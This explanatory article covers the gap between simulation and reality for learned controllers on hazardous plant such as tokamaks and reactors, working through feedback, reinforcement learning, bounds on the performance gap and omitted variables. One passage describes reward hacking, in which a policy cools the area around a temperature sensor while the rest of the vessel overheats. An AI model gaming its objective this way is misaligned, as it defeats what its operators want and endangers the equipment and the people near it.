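# The gap between simulation and reality in AI controllers for hazardous equipment

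## Learned controllers, simulators and hazardous equipment

A learned controller is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns a machine's sensor readings into commands. A computer finds the rule by trial and error, mostly on a simulator, which is a mathematical model of the machine. Trials on the machine itself would be slow, expensive and, for a fusion device or a chemical reactor, dangerous. No simulator matches its machine exactly, and engineers call the mismatch the reality gap, or the sim-to-real gap. Because of this gap, a controller that does well in simulation can do badly on the equipment, sometimes in ways that did not show up in training.

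Roboticists have faced this problem for more than thirty years, but in their field a failed transfer usually means a broken part and a few hours of lost work. The problem is harder for equipment that holds a lot of energy, because operators need good reasons to trust a controller before they first run it.

### Feedback and the classical controller

A car's cruise control is a simple control system. A sensor measures the speed, a computer compares it with the speed the driver has chosen, and an actuator (here a motor on the throttle) reduces the difference. The sensor then measures the new speed, and the cycle repeats. This is a closed loop because each command depends on how the car responded to earlier ones. In an open loop, the throttle would follow a preset schedule regardless of how the car responded. Engineers call the equipment under control the plant and the rule that turns readings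 into commands the control law. A learned control law is called a policy.

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, an online summary of a textbook chapter, gives the PID controller as one of the most common control laws. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative, and the command u follows from the error e, the difference between the desired and the measured value:

u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫e dt + Kd · de/dt

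The engineer tunes three constants, one for each term. The proportional term corrects in proportion to the present error, but it cannot remove the error entirely. On a long hill, the car needs extra throttle, and a purely proportional controller supplies it only while the car is running slow. The integral term adds up past errors, so it keeps opening the throttle until the car is back at its set speed. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, so it corrects early.

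Feedback of this kind can work even when much about the plant is unknown. In the *Introduction* to their textbook on feedback systems, Åström and Murray plot a car going from 25 to 30 metres per second under proportional and integral control, with masses from 1,000 to 3,000 kg. The car reaches the new speed in about five seconds every time, although the control law does not include the mass. This robustness is much of the reason to hope that a controller built on an imperfect model will work at all. But a feedback loop that reacts too strongly or too late can turn a small error into growing oscillations, or even a runaway. Feedback also introduces sensor noise into the plant.

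### The tokamak

Some of the most detailed evidence about learned controllers on real high-energy hardware comes from tokamaks, doughnut-shaped vessels for fusion research. A tokamak holds a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles, and uses magnetic fields to keep it off the walls. The plasma carries a large electric current of its own. By changing the voltages on coils around the vessel, a controller can move the plasma and make its cross-section rounder, taller or more triangular. The shape affects how well the plasma keeps its heat and where its exhaust lands. The Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV) in Lausanne, whose vessel is 1.5 metres high, has 19 coils for controlling the plasma's position and shape. Its real-time sensors are wire loops, magnetic probes and current meters, so the shape can only be inferred from their readings.

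The normalised pressure, or beta, is the ratio of the plasma's pressure to that of the magnetic field, though several versions exist with different normalisations. Heating raises beta, and a plasma at higher beta sits differently in the same field, so coil voltages that suited the cool plasma may not suit the hot one. Tall plasmas hold their heat better than round ones, but they are vertically unstable because a small drift up or down produces forces that enlarge the drift. Only constant correction keeps the plasma in place. If correction fails, the plasma can disrupt, which means it suddenly loses confinement, dumps its heat on the wall and loses its current, putting large forces on the surrounding metal. Small research machines usually survive disruptions, but a single one could seriously damage a machine the size of a power plant, where the plasma holds far more energy.

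Engineers conventionally control the plasma by calculating coil currents and voltages in advance, adding separate PID controllers for its vertical position, radial position and current, and usually adding an outer control loop for its shape. This generally works, but each new shape takes a lot of expert effort. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced this whole system on TCV with a single neural network that commands all 19 coils. Their set-up is an example of how such a network is trained.

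### Reinforcement learning

The designer begins with a reward function, a formula that scores the state of the plant at every time step. The algorithm then runs the policy for an episode, which is one attempt from a starting state until time runs out or something goes wrong. It uses the record of the episode to adjust the network so that commands that led to higher rewards become more likely, then repeats the process. In most of the TCV experiments, an episode was one simulated second of plasma, during which the policy issued 10,000 sets of voltages. The reward depended on how closely the plasma's current, position and shape matched their targets, and a perfect second scored 100 points. If the plasma entered a forbidden condition, such as too high a current in a coil, the episode ended with a large penalty.

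The designer thus specifies the result and leaves the algorithm to work out how to achieve it. This saves labour, but the algorithm will settle on whatever scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong.

The effect of a command may show up much later, so the algorithm needs to estimate long-term reward. Many methods do this by training two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy itself, which takes in measurements and outputs commands. The critic estimates how much reward will follow a given command, giving less weight to later rewards, and the algorithm shifts the actor towards commands with higher estimates. Only the actor runs on the plant, so the critic can be larger and more complex. Degrave and colleagues' actor had to finish its calculation within 50 microseconds on the tokamak's control computer, which limited it to 266,280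 parameters and no memory of earlier steps. Their critic had 718,337 parameters and a memory. Policies trained with a memoryless critic performed worse, even after the researchers widened that critic to more than three million parameters.

During training, the actor's commands include deliberate randomness so that the algorithm tries commands it would otherwise miss. For the real machine, the team removed the randomness and used the average command.

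### Why training happens in a simulator, and why simulators are simple

An untrained policy issues more or less arbitrary commands, and the algorithm identifies the bad ones by trying them. This can damage even cheap hardware. *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019), a paper on walking robots, lists the drawbacks of doing the search on the physical robot: there is time for only a limited number of trials, parts wear out, and some break while the search explores poor movements.

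Training also requires a very large number of trials. The TCV team ran 5,000 copies of their simulator in parallel, and training still generally took one to three days. On the tokamak, each episode would have required a separate plasma discharge, and the discharges could only have run one at a time. The team did not see records of past discharges as an obvious substitute, because they might not be varied enough and contained little or nothing on plasma shapes that nobody had yet produced. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) add that simulated experiments, unlike real ones, can be repeated exactly.

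Simulators are also kept simple because training requires so many trials. The TCV simulator advanced in 50,000 steps per simulated second, and any extra physics would have added computation to each step. Degrave and colleagues therefore chose a model that follows the plasma's current and shape but does not calculate how heating changes the pressure inside. Instead, they set the pressure to a fixed value for each episode and changed it between episodes. This is an example of domain randomisation, the practice of varying a simulator's parameters during training.

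Other simplifications come from missing knowledge, and more computing power would not fix them. Friction is hard to measure and changes as parts wear. Turbulent flow is chaotic, so even a perfect model could not reproduce a particular run. A policy's commands usually pass through the manufacturer's own electronics and firmware before reaching a motor. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that outsiders often cannot inspect this layer, let alone copy it into a simulator.

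### Hazard, control and protection

Equipment is safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. The danger usually comes from stored energy. A chemical reactor holds heat and reactive material, an aircraft has speed and height, and a tokamak has its magnets and plasma, so a wrong command can do harm just by releasing energy that is already there. The chemical industry has reduced the hazard itself by keeping smaller stocks of dangerous substances. Åström and Murray note that with less in storage, the processes upstream need tighter control. A plant made less hazardous in this way can therefore depend more on its controller.

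An operator can intervene only if a failure develops slowly enough. In the tallest plasma that Degrave and colleagues produced, the vertical instability had a growth rate above 1.4 kHz. An uncorrected drift at that rate nearly triples in 0.7 milliseconds, which is long enough for the controller to issue about seven commands but too short for an operator to react.

Aljalbout and colleagues' general recipe for robots ends with testing the policy on the real robot, adjusting the simulator based on the results and training again. This is sensible where the first few failures cause no irreversible harm. On a plant where one failure can wreck the vessel or injure someone, much of the evidence for the policy has to exist before the test.

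For these reasons a hazardous plant normally has a protection system as well as a control system. The control system continuously holds the plant at its target. The protection system acts only when a measurement crosses a limit, and then brings the plant to a safe state, for instance by opening a relief valve or cutting the power. Engineers give the two systems separate sensors and logic where they can, so that a fault in the controller does not also disable the protection. They also keep the protection simple enough to test thoroughly, which is hard to do with a network of a quarter of a million parameters.

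The policies for TCV learned to stay within limits on coil current because exceeding them in training ended the episode and lowered the reward. But they learned this behavior in the simulator, and it may fail in the same circumstances as the rest of the controller, so a penalty in the reward function can't be relied on to protect the equipment.

In practice, control and protection overlap. Automatic systems on power grids lower the voltage, split the network or disconnect users to keep the rest running, which is partly control and partly protection, and large failures still happen occasionally. Some equipment has no simple safe state; an aircraft in flight, for example, cannot just be switched off. Protective devices can also widen the gap between simulation and reality. Motor drivers cap current and voltage, and laboratories often put virtual walls around a robot, but simulators commonly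 omit these limits. A command that worked throughout training may then have a different effect on the hardware, or none.

### Where the phrase "reality gap" comes from

The term comes from evolutionary robotics, in which researchers develop controllers by keeping the better members of a population, mutating and recombining them, and testing the offspring. Testing thousands of candidates on a robot takes a long time, so simulation was attractive from the start. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992), Brooks argued that programs that worked on simulated robots were nearly certain to fail completely on real ones, because real dynamics are hard to simulate and real sensors give fuzzy and often wrong readings.

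*Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) tested how noise in a simulation affects how well a robot's behaviour matches that simulation. The researchers simulated the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, using measurements of its motors and sensors. In the simulation, they evolved small neural networks to avoid obstacles or to drive towards a lamp, with no noise, the noise level measured on the robot, or double that level. They did five runs for each task and noise level, thirty in all. They then loaded the networks onto the robot and scored, out of ten, how well its behaviour matched the simulation.

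| Average match, out of 10 | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Seeking the light | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective and there were only five runs, so the individual failures are probably more informative than the averages. In the noiseless simulation, one network circled the arena by turning exactly ninety degrees each time, and scored well. The real robot's turns varied slightly, so it drifted off the circuit and ran into things, because the network was in effect blind on one side. A network from the double-noise simulation failed for the opposite reason. It needed random noise in its light sensors to move forward, and on the real robot, which had less noise, it mostly jittered from side to side. Jakobi and colleagues concluded that simulation could work for simple cases, but expected it to become less feasible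 as a robot's interactions with its surroundings grew more complicated.

The meaning of the phrase has since shifted. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) still uses it for a difference in performance between the simulation and the real device. Aljalbout and colleagues, writing more recently about robot learning, use "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments and "performance gap" for the difference in how well a given policy does in them. The distinction is useful because one gap can be large while the other is small. A policy that tolerates the differences can succeed on the real equipment after training on a crude simulator, and Aljalbout and colleagues argue that an exact replica is neither achievable nor necessary. Conversely, a slight variation in the angle of the Khepera's ninety-degree turns, absent from the simulator, was enough to ruin the policy.

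## What the gap is and how model error becomes control error

Take one policy, π, and run it many times in the simulator and many times on the plant. Write J_sim(π) for its average total reward in the simulator and J_real(π) for its average total reward on the plant. The performance gap is the difference:

G(π) = J_sim(π) − J_real(π)

A positive gap means that the policy does worse on the plant than in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues use the absolute difference, but on a hazardous plant the sign matters, because a policy that beats its simulated score is rarely the problem. The gap also depends on the policy, so two policies trained in the same simulator for the same plant will usually have different gaps.

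Model error is a property of the simulator. Researchers measure it by putting the simulator and the plant in the same state, issuing the same command to both, and comparing what happens next. The error varies from state to state, so they summarize it as one number, either the worst case or an average. Aljalbout and colleagues average over the states and commands that occur on the real system. They also measure errors in the simulated sensors separately, since a simulator can produce the wrong camera image even when it gets the motion right.

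A simulator can have a large model error and still give a small performance gap. Cruise control works across a threefold range of car masses, so a simulator with the wrong mass would do little harm. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give a more extreme example, in which a television in the background shows static. A simulator that omits the static predicts the scene very badly, yet every policy earns exactly the same reward in it as in reality, because the static affects nothing relevant to the task.

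Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy may then visit repeatedly. Suppose a simulator of a chemical reactor is perfect except in a narrow band of high temperatures, where it omits a side reaction and is completely wrong, with an error of 1. The plant's operators spent 0.1% of their time in that band, so the simulator's average error over their records is only 0.001. If the reward favours running hot, a trained policy might spend half its time in the band, and the simulator's average error would then be 0.5.

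### Failures of other kinds

A policy can also fail because the designer wrote the wrong reward, a problem known as reward hacking. If the reward depends on the temperature at one sensor, a policy might cool the area around that sensor and let the rest of the vessel overheat. It would score equally well in the simulator and on the plant, so the performance gap would be zero and a better simulator would not help. Dann and colleagues treat reward hacking as mathematically parallel to the exploitation of a simulator, because in both cases an algorithm optimises an imperfect stand-in for what people want.

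In an adversarial attack, someone chooses a disturbance that makes the policy fail, for example by slightly altering its sensor readings. The same attack may well succeed in the simulator. A performance gap can arise without an attacker, because the plant differs from its model. A policy that is very sensitive to its inputs is vulnerable to both.

Ordinary overfitting is closer to the reality gap. An overfitted policy does well in the episodes it trained on and badly in new episodes from the same simulator. More training episodes will usually fix this, but they won't fix a difference in dynamics. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study policies that learn by imitating an expert, and show that even unlimited training data guarantees nothing if the new environment leads to states that the training environment never produced. An engineer can check a policy for overfitting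 without running it on the plant, by testing it on new simulated episodes. If it does well in those but badly on the plant, that suggests a reality gap.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma is the standard result for bounding the performance gap for a given model error. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on exploration.

The lemma assumes that each step's reward lies between 0 and R and that a reward k steps ahead has weight gᵏ, where g is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The largest possible return is therefore R/(1−g), and 1/(1−g) is roughly the number of steps that matter. With g = 0.99, that is about 100 steps, or a hundredth of a second for a controller issuing 10,000 commands a second.

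The lemma measures model error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the plant give to any event at the next step. If e = 0.01, then whatever the state and command, the two never disagree by more than one percentage point about the chance of anything happening next. Under these conditions, for any policy,

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ g·e·R/(1−g)²

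The proof is short. Let D be the largest difference between the simulated and real returns from any starting state. Both systems pay the same reward for the first step, so any difference comes later and carries a factor of g. Part of it arises because the simulator moves to the wrong next state with probability up to e. Being in the wrong state can cost at most a whole return, R/(1−g), so this part is at most g·e·R/(1−g). The rest arises because, even from the correct next state, the simulated and real returns may differ, by at most D. Hence

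D ≤ g·e·R/(1−g) + g·D

and solving for D gives the lemma. One factor of 1/(1−g) reflects how much a single wrong step can cost, and the other reflects how many steps can go wrong.

With R = 1 and e = 0.01, a discount factor of 0.9 gives a bound of 0.9 out of a possible 10, which is useful. At 0.99, the bound is 99 out of a possible 100. Under the lemma, a simulator that is never off by more than one percentage point could therefore be wrong about nearly the entire return.

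Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that some of this pessimism comes from the proof. The recursion adds a fresh error of e at every step, and after enough steps the total misplaced probability exceeds 100%, which is impossible. They instead track how much probability the simulated and real systems still share. At least a fraction 1−e of it survives each step, so at least (1−e)ᵗ survives t steps, or about 37% after 100 steps at e = 0.01. When the rewards match, the new bound is

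R/(1−g) − R/(1−g(1−e))

| Discount factor g | Largest possible return | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

(All for R = 1 and e = 0.01.)

Lobel and Parr construct a pair of systems that reaches the new bound exactly, so the bound cannot be improved without extra assumptions. Their construction is easy to adapt to a hazardous plant. In the simulator, the plant runs forever and earns 1 at every step. In reality, there is a 1% chance at each step that it trips and shuts down for good, earning nothing afterwards. With g = 0.99, the simulated return is 100 and the real one is 50.3. A rare trip that the simulator omits is a realistic fault, so a bound of this size matters in practice.

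*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives a simpler rule for tasks with a fixed number of steps. After H steps, the total variation between the simulated and real states is at most H·e or 1, whichever is smaller, where e is the error per step. A one-second episode on the TCV tokamak has 10,000 control steps, so the rule constrains the final state only if the error per step is below 0.0001.

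The lemma compares a single policy in two systems, but a designer also wants to know how much performance is lost by training in the simulator rather than on the plant. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that is best in the simulator, when run on the plant, falls short of the plant's best policy by at most twice the lemma's bound. The bound doubles because the simulator may underestimate the plant's best policy by up to one full bound and overestimate the chosen policy by up to another. In the example, the maximum loss is 1.65 out of 10 with g = 0.9 and 99.5 out of 100 with g = 0.99, so in the second case the guarantee is again nearly worthless. Results specific to domain randomisation, such as those in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), also measure performance against the best policy for the plant.

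### Worst-case error and average error

In the lemma, e is the worst error over all states and commands, which nobody can measure on a real plant. Data from past operation gives only an average error. Dann and colleagues connect the two with a coverage constant, κ, defined so that the new policy visits no combination of state and command more than κ times as often as that combination appears in the data. The average error multiplied by κ can then replace the worst-case error. In the reactor example, the policy spends 50% of its time in a band that makes up 0.1% of the data, so κ is at least 500. If the policy goes somewhere the data never covered, κ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

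This is awkward for reinforcement learning, since training often aims to find a way of running the plant that its operators have not tried. The further the policy departs from past operation, the less useful the old data is for checking it.

Dann and colleagues tested whether it helps to collect data where the simulator is most wrong. In five simulated control tasks, they trained each model on data that under-represented difficult regions, such as contact with the ground or joint limits. In the pendulum task, their method cut prediction error in the difficult regions from 0.178 to 0.081 but raised the average error from 0.055 to 0.076, so a comparison of averages alone would have favored the model trained without it.

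In a second experiment, they trained new policies entirely inside learned simulators for four tasks. Policies trained in their simulators came close to the best achievable return in all four, while those trained in a conventional learned simulator failed to reach meaningful performance in three. The two approaches gathered data and fitted the model differently, so the result does not isolate the effect of either difference. The "real" environment was another simulator, MuJoCo, so the experiment provides little evidence about wear or faulty sensors.

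### Deterministic simulators and growing errors

Total variation also ignores how far apart two outcomes are, which is a serious drawback for physical equipment. Many simulators are deterministic, meaning they predict a single next state. If the simulator predicts a temperature of 300.000 degrees and the plant reaches 300.001, the two have given 100% probability to different outcomes, so the total variation is 1, the same as if the plant had reached 900 degrees. With e = 1 and g = 0.9, the original lemma allows a gap of 90, although the largest possible gap is 10.

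*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) therefore measures how far apart the predictions are. For random outcomes it uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability would have to move to turn one prediction into the other. When each prediction is a single value, this is the distance between the two values, 0.001 degrees in the example.

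Let e now stand for the largest error in the predicted state after one step, in physical units. The other ingredient is a number L, the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast small differences spread: two states a distance d apart are at most L·d apart one step later, under the same command. After one step, the simulated and real states differ by at most e. At the next step that difference grows or shrinks by a factor of up to L, and the simulator adds a new error of up to e. After T steps the total is at most

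e + eL + eL² + … + eLᵀ⁻¹ = e(Lᵀ−1)/(L−1)

| L | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8e | 20e |
| 1 | 10e | 100e |
| 1.05 | 13e | 2,600e |
| 1.15 | 20e | 8,000,000e |

When L is below 1, the effects of a disturbance on the plant fade over time. For example, if the simulator starts a warm tank in a cool room one degree too hot, the simulated and real tanks both drift towards room temperature and the discrepancy shrinks. With L = 0.95, the accumulated error cannot exceed 20e, however long the run. When L is above 1, the plant can amplify disturbances, as with a pole balanced on its end or a reaction that speeds up as it heats.

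The tallest TCV plasma is an extreme case. If uncorrected, its vertical drift nearly triples in seven control steps, which corresponds to an L of about 1.15 per step. At that rate, a prediction error of a thousandth of a millimetre per step would in theory grow to eight metres within a hundredth of a second, about five times the height of the vessel, though the plasma would hit the wall long before that. No feasible improvement to the simulator would make a prediction that far ahead reliable.

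The plasma still stays up because the controller keeps correcting it. Asadi and colleagues derive their formula for a fixed sequence of commands (open-loop operation). In a closed loop, the relevant L describes the plant and policy together, and feedback can tolerate a poor model because it can make this L smaller. Suppose the plant multiplies a deviation x by 1.05 at each step, and the policy measures x and subtracts 0.10x. Together they multiply the deviation by 0.95 at each step, and the same small model errors add up to at most 20e instead of 2,600e.

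If the real actuator has 40% of its simulated strength, the policy's correction subtracts only 0.04x, and the deviation grows by a factor of 1.01 per step. The loop is therefore unstable on the plant even though it is stable in the simulator. A delay that the simulator omits can have a similar effect. With the weaker actuator, the one-step error is 0.06x, which is tiny near the target and grows as the plant drifts away, so no single value of e covers the whole run. Tests run only near the target would make the simulator look almost perfect.

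Simulating for less time can limit the growth. Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that short simulated runs, started from states recorded on the real system, reduce the error in the return. With L = 1.05, cutting the run from 100 steps to 10 reduces the maximum state error from 2,600e to 13e. But the runs can start only from states the plant has already visited, which on a hazardous plant excludes most of the dangerous ones. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another remedy, restricting the L of a model learned from data. This can smooth out erratic predictions, but if the plant is unstable, forcing L below 1 increases the model's one-step error.

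### From the wrong state to the wrong return

An error in the state matters only if it changes the reward. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) divides the difference between real and simulated return into a response error, where the simulator gives the wrong reward for a state the plant reaches, and a state-displacement error, where the plant reaches different states from the simulator. In most control problems the designer defines the reward as a function of the state and the command, so the response error is zero and the entire gap comes from displacement.

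If the reward changes gradually with the state, a small displacement reduces the reward only slightly. Many proofs assume that the return also changes gradually with the state. Fan and Ramadge argue that this assumption is generally unrealistic, because at the boundary between stability and instability a tiny change in state causes a large change in return. In their example, a nudge to one leg makes a robot fall over and lose its future reward. A tokamak near a disruption has the same kind of boundary. An error of a millimetre has almost no effect on one side of it, but on the other side the same error ends the discharge early and perhaps damages the machine. An engineer cannot tell these cases apart from an average error in millimetres, and also needs to know how close the policy runs to the boundary.

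### Why the best simulated score is too high

The discussion so far applies to any policy. A trained policy is a special case because the training algorithm selected it for its high score in the simulator.

Every simulated score is the policy's real performance plus an error. Choosing the policy with the highest score favours policies that perform well in reality, but also policies whose errors are positive. The chosen policy's score is therefore too high on average, even if errors are as likely to be negative as positive. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) calls this the simulation optimisation bias.

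In one analysis, the plant's unknown properties, such as its masses and friction, are random quantities, and each policy's score is its average return over n sampled settings. The bias is the expected score of the policy that scores highest on the sample, minus the true average return of the truly best policy. It can't be negative, because the winner scores at least as well as the truly best policy on any sample, and the truly best policy's score is correct on average. The proof fails if the scores are wrong on average, for instance because every sampled simulator lacks the same physical effect. The winner's score could then be too high or too low, although selection still pushes it upwards.

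Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good in reality and their scoring errors are independent and normally distributed. The highest score will then be too high by about 3.2 standard deviations of the scoring error on average. This overestimate grows slowly with the number of policies, from 1.5 standard deviations for ten policies to 4.9 for a million. If the policies differ in real quality, and quality varies as much as the errors do, the top-scoring policy among 1,000 is overrated by about 2.3 standard deviations of the error, because part of its lead reflects real quality.

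In actual training, the errors are far from independent, because successive policies are near copies of each other that pass through similar states and pick up similar errors. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.9, the expected overrating of the top-scoring policy among 1,000 falls from 3.2 to about 1.0 standard deviations. The shared part of the error remains, but it raises or lowers all the scores together, so it does not affect which policy scores highest, and comparing policies within the same simulator will not reveal it.

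Other features of training make the bias worse than the calculation suggests. Each reinforcement learning update moves the policy towards higher simulated reward, so training can reach errors that a random draw of 1,000 policies would almost never include. The errors also need not be normally distributed. An error of ten standard deviations practically never occurs under a normal distribution, but a simulator that omits a motor's voltage limit can be wrong by a very large amount once a policy commands enough voltage. The figure of 3.2 is therefore best read as an illustration, and the upward direction of the bias is much better established than its size.

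Muratore and colleagues also ran hardware tests on two laboratory devices, a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its centre and a cart that balances a pole. They trained policies on a single simulator using the manufacturer's parameter values, and these policies solved both tasks in simulation. On the real devices, where each policy had 40 trials with the ball and ten with the pole, they failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial. The ball was controllable, since a conventional controller had moved it to its starting position before each trial. But the test cannot separate the effect of optimisation from that of model error alone, because even a policy chosen without regard to its score might have failed if the simulator had the wrong friction or delay.

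*Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin* (Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues, 2023) attributes the gap to this bias, and also to model mismatch, noise and actuation delays. These causes overlap, because the optimiser exploits mismatches and omitted delays, but the distinction matters when checking a finished policy. Scoring the policy again on newly sampled simulator settings removes the part of its score that came from a lucky sample. Any error common to all the settings remains, and finding it requires measurements from the plant or a simulator built on different assumptions.

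## What goes wrong when the simulator leaves out a variable

When a simulator has the same error at every setting, the reason is usually that it has no setting for the thing that is wrong. For example, a simulated pump might have an adjustable strength but no delay between the command and the flow, so an engineer who tries every strength will never see a delay.

An omitted variable is a quantity that the simulator leaves out or holds fixed, whereas a wrong parameter is a quantity that it includes but gives the wrong value. Real models often have both faults. TRC's *Insights from the Odessa II Power System Disturbance*, a consultancy's summary of an inquiry into solar plants in Texas, lists incorrect parameters in the plants' models separately from missing protections or controls.

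A wrong value and a missing variable need different remedies. An engineer can correct a wrong value by measuring the plant and adjusting the simulator to match. If a variable is missing, the same procedure adjusts parameters that were not the source of the error. *CLASH* (He, Guo et al., 2026), a paper on robots that strike and push blocks, points out that tuning a fixed set of physical parameters cannot capture effects the simulator does not model. The tuning can still appear to succeed. If the real pump responds late, an engineer fitting a simulator without delays may conclude that the pump is weak. The fitted simulator will then match the records but predict wrongly when commands change faster than they did in those records.

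Leaving out a variable can amount to giving it the wrong value. A simulator that omits friction, for example, sets it to zero. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one policy on a detailed model of a pendulum on a cart and another on a simplified model. The simplified model had no damping at the cart or the hinge, ignored the motor's inertia and replaced the equations of motion with linear approximations. Both policies balanced the pendulum in simulation. On the laboratory device, the policy from the simplified model failed in three of five runs and caused constant shaking in the other two. The policy from the detailed model kept the pendulum up even when the researchers' taps moved it by as much as 14 degrees.

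Xu and Tran suspect that the policy failed because the simpler model left out cart damping. Their evidence is indirect, though, because the same policy also balanced the detailed model in simulation, which included damping, and only slightly overran the permitted track. Something missing from both models, such as sensor noise or a delay, probably contributed.

### Kinds of omitted variable

Omitted variables fall into five rough categories: hidden states, delays and lags, actuator limits, outside disturbances, and slow drift. People or conventional controllers ran the plants in the examples below, so these cases are evidence about faulty models, not learned policies.

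A hidden state is a quantity inside the plant that affects what happens next but has no sensor of its own. A well-known example in fission reactors is xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons and so slows the reaction. It forms mainly from the decay of another fission product over several hours, and the reactor's neutrons destroy it, so after a cut in power it builds up for hours before it declines. Two reactors at the same power can contain very different amounts of xenon and respond differently to the same movement of the control rods. The plasma pressure that the TCV simulator held fixed within each episode is also a hidden state.

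A delay postpones the whole effect of a command, while a lag makes the effect arrive gradually. Late responses can make a boiling-water reactor unstable. The water that cools the core also slows the neutrons, which keeps the reaction going, so more steam means less power. *Instability in BWR NPPs* describes how a change in the steam content changes the power, which then changes the steam content. Steam takes time to rise through the core, so this correction comes late, and under some conditions the power swings up and down instead of settling. A stability study for the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that no simulation can reproduce these instabilities by imposing boundary conditions, because they arise from the feedback loop itself. A model that fixes the flow into the core in advance breaks that loop.

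Actuator limits helped cause a loss of solar power on the Texas grid in June 2022. Solar plants feed the grid through inverters, electronic converters that can carry only so much current. A fault near Odessa led many of the plants to cut their output, although the grid's equipment had cleared the fault normally, according to *June 2022 Odessa Disturbance* by NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid. One cause, according to NERC's *2022 Odessa Disturbance Webinar*, was that the inverters' controls drove the current above its rating during the fault, which tripped the inverters. ERCOT (2022), the Texas grid operator, put the loss at 1,709 megawatts across 14 solar sites, compared with 1,112 megawatts in a nearly identical event a year earlier.

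The plants' models had not predicted this. ESIG's *Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?* reports that, for about 1,700 megawatts of affected plants, no model could recreate how its plant behaved during the fault. Fixing a single omission did not solve the problem. In a November update, ERCOT (2022) lists a "Plant B" that lost 150 megawatts in 2021 when a protective function tripped on a loss of synchronism. The corrective action was to disable that function, but in 2022 the plant lost 133 megawatts when another protective function reacted to a sudden jump in the phase of the voltage.

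A simulator could model a reactor's core perfectly and still leave out outside disturbances such as faults, weather and people. On 9 March 1988, a technician testing a water-level instrument at LaSalle Unit 2, a boiling-water reactor in Illinois, opened the wrong valve. NRC's *Information Notice No. 88-39* (1988) describes what followed. The feedwater controls received a false high reading, and their response eventually tripped both of the pumps that drive water through the core. The flow fell, and the feedwater became colder, which raised the power. About five minutes after the pumps tripped, the operators saw the power swinging between 25 and 50% every two to three seconds.

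LaSalle also illustrates slow drift. The licensing calculation had given the core a decay ratio of 0.60, meaning each power swing should be 60% as large as the one before, so an oscillation would soon die out. When the manufacturer, General Electric, repeated the analysis with data from the event, the result depended strongly on the core's power distribution, which changes as the fuel burns, and on the coolant's flow and temperature. The NRC concluded that the licensing figure did not reliably indicate stability under all the conditions of a fuel cycle. Machines with moving parts also drift, and Aljalbout and colleagues list wear and temperature among the effects that robot simulators often overlook.

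### An omitted lag, worked through

Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* contains a small example of a lag that hardly shows until someone closes the loop. The simulator's plant is

100/(s+1)

This is a transfer function, a compact way of writing a differential equation in which s stands for the rate of change. It means that dy/dt = −y + 100u, where u is the command and y is the output. The real plant is

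100/((s+1)(0.025s+1)²)

The real plant behaves like the simulated one with two extra lags between the controller's command and its effect, perhaps a slow valve followed by a slow heater. When the input to a lag changes, its output moves 63% of the way to the new value in 0.025 seconds.

In open loop, the simulator and the plant are hard to tell apart. If u jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, both outputs climb towards 100. After one second the simulator is at 63.2 and the plant at 61.3, and the curves are never more than 4.5 apart. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a page of documentation for control software, adds noise to readings taken every tenth of a second and says it is very difficult to tell which model fits best. That is true by eye. A formal statistical comparison would usually pick the right model, but only if someone had included a model with the lags among the candidates.

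A proportional controller sets the command to c times the error. The loop gain k is the controller's gain times the plant's, so k = 100c. In the simulator, errors shrink with a time constant of 1/(1+k) seconds, so the loop is stable at every positive gain and gets faster as the gain rises. With unit feedback (c = 1), k is 100, and the simulated output responds with a time constant of about a hundredth of a second and settles at about 99% of its target.

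On the real plant, the behaviour depends on the solutions of

(s+1)(0.025s+1)² + k = 0

which multiplies out to

0.000625s³ + 0.050625s² + 1.05s + (1+k) = 0

A solution with a positive real part means that a disturbance grows. The Routh test checks for this without solving the equation. For a cubic as³ + bs² + ds + f whose coefficients are all positive, every disturbance dies out exactly when b·d is greater than a·f. Here that requires

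0.050625 × 1.05 > 0.000625 × (1+k)

so k must be below about 84. Unit feedback has a loop gain of 100, which is too high. The output swings about seven times a second, and the swings double in size roughly every half-second.

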